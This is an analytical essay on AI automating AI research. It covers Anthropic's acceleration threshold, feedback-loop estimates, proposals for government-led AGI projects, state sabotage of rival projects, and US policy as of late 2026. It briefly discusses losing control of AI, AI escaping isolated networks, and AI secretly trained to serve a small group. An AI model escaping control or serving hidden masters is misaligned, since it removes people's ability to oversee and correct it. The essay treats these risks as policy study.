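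In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to see whether language models had made discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms more frequent. Counting discoveries needs no access to companies and avoids some problems with benchmarks, but the count can also rise because more people are looking or because they choose easier problems. The records on algorithms are the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, since better algorithms can feed back into AI, while mathematics could progress faster without any such feedback.

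### Anthropic's warning threshold

The estimates matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below 2 times, but it conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the same report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

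In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The disagreement is partly about which side of a sharp threshold a very uncertain measurement falls on, since nobody could tell an acceleration of 1.9 from one of 2.1 with these data.

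### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more. Cotra works backwards from the doubling:

1. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Allowing for other causes of the acceleration, she uses 2 to 3.
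2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, multiplying labour by 4 only doubles research effort. Labour therefore has to become 2^2 to 3^2, or 4 to 9, times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner. After several months, the uplift needed to maintain the new pace may be about 10.

The last figure is close to the average of 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls, where staff answered by clicking an emoji. But the figure depends on a chain of assumptions, and METR gave the polls little weight. The second step assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 1. If σ were 0.71, making research 2.5 times as fast would take about 11 times the labour instead of about 6.

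An uplift of 1.6, by contrast, would multiply research effort by only √1.6, or about 1.26. If algorithms contribute half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by about 13 per cent. Either AI has become much more useful to researchers since that early 2026 estimate, or most of Anthropic's acceleration has another cause. The rapid growth in AI's share of research work supports the first possibility, and nostalgebraist's argument supports the second.

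### Whether the feedback sustains itself

In the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research about 9 per cent more productive, short of the 15 per cent that self-sustaining acceleration requires. A simplified version shows where these figures come from. Suppose that the returns to research effort, *r*, equal 1. When algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, research effort also has to grow 2.7-fold to keep up the pace. If that gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to the index, the effort needed per point is

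1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent

For comparison, a reported fourfold uplift in engineers' productivity while the index rose by 16 points gives

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent

The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required an uplift of almost 12.

The 12-fold uplift in the October polls does not close the gap, because the models had also improved since employees gave the fourfold estimate. If the index rose another 10 points between the two estimates, the average return would be ln(12) ÷ 26, or just under 10 per cent. The return over those last 10 points alone would be ln(3) ÷ 10, or 11 per cent. That increase would fit Cunningham and colleagues' observation that the feedback has been getting stronger, but both estimates are informal and people may have understood them differently.

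A doubled pace is compatible with feedback this weak because Anthropic is still adding staff and chips. In the growth equation, if λ and β are both 1 and these other inputs grow steadily, software progress eventually settles at a higher pace:

long-run speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − strength of the feedback)

Here, the strength of the feedback is the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1 per cent. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace of software progress and 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast, but progress does not keep accelerating in either case.

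If the company stopped adding staff and chips, the difference would become clear. Suppose software used to double every 4.5 months and now doubles every 2.25. At a strength of 0.6, the next doublings would take 3.0, 3.9 and 5.2 months, so within about nine months progress would be slower than before AI sped it up. Above a strength of 1, each doubling would take less time than the one before. METR's assessment covers a period when other inputs were growing, so it isn't enough by itself to show which case applies.

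Both the return and the threshold are uncertain. If the true uplift over 16 points was twofold instead of fourfold, the return is only about 4 per cent a point. The fourfold figure also describes engineers, and research as a whole gains less if it has to wait for experiments. On the other hand, the threshold may be too high. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, while training compute grows fourfold and the index rises as fast as before, *r* rises to 1.6. But each gain in efficiency then adds fewer points to the index, so the threshold falls only to about 12 per cent. The feedback was probably still below the threshold in autumn 2026, but the margin is small enough that better data could reverse this conclusion.

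AI companies already have some of those data. Cunningham and colleagues most want a breakdown of R&D spending, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The growth rate would improve the estimate of the threshold, and AI's share of advances would help replace employees' guesses about uplift with measurements. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other findings.

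## Government-led projects to build advanced AI

If AI companies are close to automating their own research, governments have to decide how much of that work to leave to them. Since 2024, some people in American AI and politics have called for a government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Much of their case, like the strongest objections to it, depends on takeoff being fast.

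### Five ways a state could act

People use "a Manhattan Project for AI" to mean quite different arrangements. The main options, including regulation without any state project, are:

| Arrangement | Who builds the systems | Number of leading projects | Who decides whether to train the next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Government staff or a contractor | One, if the state also stops private rivals | The government |
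| Merger under state direction | The combined staff of former rivals | One | The government, through the merged company |
| Public–private partnership | Companies, with state money, chips or security | One or several | Companies, within the terms of a contract |
| International laboratory | Staff from the member states | One, if members give up their own projects | The member governments |
| Regulation only | Companies | Several | Companies, unless a regulator stops them |

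The categories overlap. Aschenbrenner's proposal lies between a merger and a partnership. He compares it to the US defence department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and expects the leading companies to agree more or less voluntarily to merge. Regulation can also come close to control, because a government that can block any new model has great influence over companies it doesn't own.

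### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

Aschenbrenner makes his argument in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of his 2024 series. He presents it mainly as a prediction that the US government will take charge by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people want it to. But he also argues that it should, in four steps:

1. *An intelligence explosion is near.* He expected one to be under way by 2028 or 2029, with automated researchers making a decade of progress in a year.
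2. *The leader will gain a decisive military advantage.* He thinks that a lead of months could decide a war, and that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
3. *Companies can't protect the technology.* China would steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a private company probably can't withstand the full effort of a major state's spies.
4. *The state must therefore take charge.* It would guard the data centres, vet the researchers and provide a chain of command. It could also use part of its lead to solve safety problems, while competing companies might feel forced to rush.

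The second step depends on a fast takeoff as much as the first does. If one country is three months ahead of another at today's pace, its AI is better by three months of progress. If both countries speed up tenfold and the gap stays at three months, the leader's AI is better by what would be 30 months of progress at today's pace.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a gradual takeoff would probably not have this effect. Other states could keep up by running their own projects, or would see the danger early enough to interfere. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country with far better AI could still lose its cities in a nuclear war unless it could find the other side's submarines or shoot down its missiles. Either would require equipment as well as intelligence, so even a very fast software explosion might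 not produce a decisive military lead for years.

The security claim depends least on the speed of takeoff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, a Saudi national, whom the FBI arrested. Neither report shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading model. A fast takeoff would make such a theft more serious, because the thief could immediately use the model for AI research.

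The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a government could guard several companies' data centres without merging the companies or directing their research. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, but he doubts that a regulator could keep up with an intelligence explosion. He expects the situation to change every week during one, and officials to face choices such as whether to delay a training run by three months when a rival may have stolen the last model.

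His other reason for state control is political. He thinks private chief executives should not command what will be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that the institutions that control the armed forces have proved themselves over centuries. He says special governance structures at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that governments often work poorly. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale programme did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject, since he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

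### How much compute a project could gather

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that such a programme could carry out. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of national income as the United States spent on the Apollo Moon programme at its peak. One version of their calculation is:

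1. Apollo's peak share was about 0.8 per cent of GDP, or $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project's was half as large.
2. The project spends this amount for three years. Hardware takes 80 per cent of the money, and performance per dollar rises by 30 per cent a year.
3. All the chips then work on one model for 100 days, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.
4. The run uses about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations.

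A second method, based on Nvidia's projected sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalent chips and about 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used and 400 times as many as Grok 4 used. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought gas power stations already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government used its emergency powers to speed up construction.

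According to one analysis, a government-led project could bring compute growth forward by about two years, and pooling existing chips would by itself bring it forward by about one year. Its caveats are that large training runs require preliminary experiments, which take time, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

State funding would make less difference now than it would have in 2025. The largest cloud companies are investing more than three times as much in 2026 as the annual budget Berg and Ho imagined for a government project, though not all of that money goes to AI chips. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined.

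The main remaining advantage of a government-led project is that it could pool companies' compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, about twice as much as OpenAI alone. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would double its compute in about six months anyway, so pooling would gain the project only about that much time. To gain a full year, the project would also have to take chips that cloud companies now rent to other customers.

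The gain would also happen only once. If twice the compute let a merged company run twice as many automated researchers and experiments, its research effort would double. At a λ of 0.5, software would then improve about 1.4 times as fast. That would be useful, but it matters far less than whether the feedback sustains itself or fades. Sharing the companies' secret algorithms might help as much as sharing their chips.

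### Sabotage by rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would not let a government-led project to build advanced AI finish. They imagine the US government sending chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, to a desert compound that satellites could easily observe. China would have a reason to stop the project early, because it would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded and in danger if the Americans lost control of their AI.

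"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares attack first. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders might damage a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The state would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage them during construction.

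Hendrycks and his co-authors want to preserve this standoff. They suggest that states tell one another how they would respond to each kind of threat, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. They also think people would probably lose control if they let AI research run itself at full speed. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly accepted a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent.

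The risk of sabotage is a strong objection to a bid for military dominance, but it also applies to private projects. A rival afraid of superintelligence would have much the same reason to attack a company about to build it. A national project would attract more attention, however, because it would make the government's intentions clear and put more of the country's AI in one place.

The standoff might not be stable either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, and every crisis would then carry a risk of war.

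An explosion driven by software would also be harder for a rival to detect. A rival could watch a project that depended on enormous amounts of new compute, because a 7.4-gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. But a software-only explosion would use existing data centres, which might look the same from a satellite even as progress sped up tenfold. The rival would need spies inside the company to know when to act, and it might attack too late or attack a harmless project because it feared the worst.

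### Whether racing is a trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind the race to superintelligence but argue that they make racing a mistake. If the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have a reason to go to war to prevent it. They cite a war game in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A decisive advantage also requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control each new system. Finally, an AI that could defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home.

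Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the project's results, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. If they can't, the rival may decide that only an attack can stop the project. A rival that thought it might still win would have less reason to attack, but the race would then be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With illustrative scores, their example looks like this:

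| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The United States should therefore hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

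This low threshold comes from the low score for winning alone. If winning were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that China wouldn't race before choosing not to race itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. So the model doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on how much winning is worth. Aschenbrenner thinks a competent project could keep control of superintelligence and use it to protect democracy, so he would give winning a much higher score.

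Verification matters in both cases. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, they would do better not to build it.

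Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be very large and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This argument was more convincing in 2024, because AI companies now use the same models, and often the same kinds of chips, to serve customers and to automate research. An inspector who counted chips would notice a huge training run but might miss a change in how existing chips were used. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

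### One project or several

People who want the United States to stay ahead may doubt that it should have only one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several and finds that most of the supposed advantages could favor either approach.

Competition gives American AI companies a reason to neglect safety, and merging them into one government-led project would end most of it. But governments could also reduce this pressure through regulation, and competition sometimes improves safety, as when companies examine one another's models or try to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the merger increased the American lead, the United States would have more time to pause before building superintelligence. However, China might respond by merging its own companies, and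 American leaders who had justified the project as a race would find it politically difficult to stop.

A single project has fewer systems to defend and better access to government help with security, but it is also a more valuable target. Suppose spies make five attempts to steal a company's model weights, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. If a merger halves each attempt's chance of success but doubles the number of attempts, the overall chance only falls to 40 per cent. Forethought thinks that the government could instead require or provide strong security at several companies, and that a merger would do more to keep weights from small states and criminals than from China.

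Forethought considers concentration of power the main reason to avoid a merger. Without a rival at the same level, fewer outside experts could notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to serve a small group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A government could write rules against such abuses, but Forethought questions what would stop a powerful enough project from ignoring them. Competition is a check that relies less on the project's goodwill.

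Aschenbrenner sees a greater danger in private companies, because the head of one with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He thinks elected institutions are the best available check. He would make the leaders of a government project subject to Senate confirmation, unlike those of the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from the vice president. This is a weak answer to Katzke and Futerman, who point out that existing institutions have never had to restrain anyone with the advantage superintelligence would give.

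The speed of takeoff affects this argument too. In a gradual takeoff, several companies would probably stay close together, and merging them would remove a check on power. In a very fast one, a single company might pull far ahead even without a merger, and the choice would be between a powerful company and a powerful state. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

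### A "CERN for AI"

An international laboratory would avoid giving one country control of advanced AI. Proposals for one often take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory jointly funded by its member states. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the idea to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and say that policymakers have shown less interest in an international laboratory than in a national project.

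The laboratory's membership determines which problem it can solve. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies, modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Britain and the United States to build the atomic bomb together. The alliance would bring in more talent and give its members some control over one another. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. But China would remain outside the alliance, so it would have the same reason to sabotage this project as it would an American one. Including China in the laboratory would remove much of that reason.

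Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the advantages and disadvantages of such a project, tentatively favours it, and drafts a treaty in plain English. But Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished and part of a line of research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

A joint laboratory would also need a ban on secret national projects, and therefore the same inspections as an agreement to hold back. Its own researchers would be another risk. If a member country left with a copy of the latest model, it could immediately start automating research in its own data centres. The other members would have time to respond in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one a few weeks might be enough for that country to get ahead. Governments might take years to negotiate a treaty setting up the laboratory, while some forecasters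 expect AI to automate AI research in 2027.

### What governments had done by December 2026

No government has publicly merged its leading AI companies or started a project of the kind Aschenbrenner described. The closest American programme in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's and puts the Department of Energy in charge of combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. The mission is meant to speed up science using AI, not to build human-level AI.

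European and Chinese programmes have also had other aims. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched an H100, one site would have had about 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services.

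The US government became much more involved in AI in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers ordinary AI, so its use doesn't mean that the government has begun to build superintelligence. The White House also announced an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

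Five days later Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups. Hashim and Irwin report that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked for a system for reporting incidents. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it has since told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

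These steps partly fit Aschenbrenner's prediction, since national security officials now have a central role. But companies still own the chips and models and run the research. He expected the full project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

Congress has concentrated on regulation. Three bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

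| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | The government could limit how fast capabilities or inputs grow and require human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | No direct limit on pace |
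| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Names recursive self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk |

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the addition to the FRONTIER Act, as well as California proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

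None of these bills had become law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the main three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, but the government's emergency power to halt development would apply almost immediately.

### Reporting rules and pacing

Chan and colleagues propose policies that governments could adopt without building AI themselves. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Companies would report what share of research advances comes from AI, how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they supervise AI that does research. Independent auditors might test systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations.

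They also suggest ways to slow an explosion. A government could require a company to have adequate safety measures before continuing, or limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period. It could prepare to pause particular research jobs with the help of data centre operators. Some systems might have to run on isolated networks to prevent them from escaping and make them harder to steal.

The design of such limits depends on what drives AI progress. A cap on new chips would slow AI considerably if better algorithms depend on larger training runs and more experiments, but it would do little against a software-only explosion. To limit that, a regulator would have to restrict the use of AI in research or directly limit the growth of capabilities, both of which are harder to measure than chip deliveries. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on either inputs or capabilities, so it depends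 less on one theory of progress.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government might also abuse rules by slowing every company except a favourite. That would concentrate power much as a state project would, but without the public debate that a merger would probably cause. If only one country slowed down, others could overtake it, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments prepare ways to verify a possible international agreement and practise their responses in war games.

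A company can also slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in December and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks.

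Amodei also announced an experiment that affects the feedback loop more directly, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If new models arrive every three months, this makes each round of the loop about 15 per cent longer. If automation shortened the rounds to one month, the same wait would make them almost 50 per cent longer. A fixed wait therefore slows progress more as the rounds get shorter, but only at companies that observe it.
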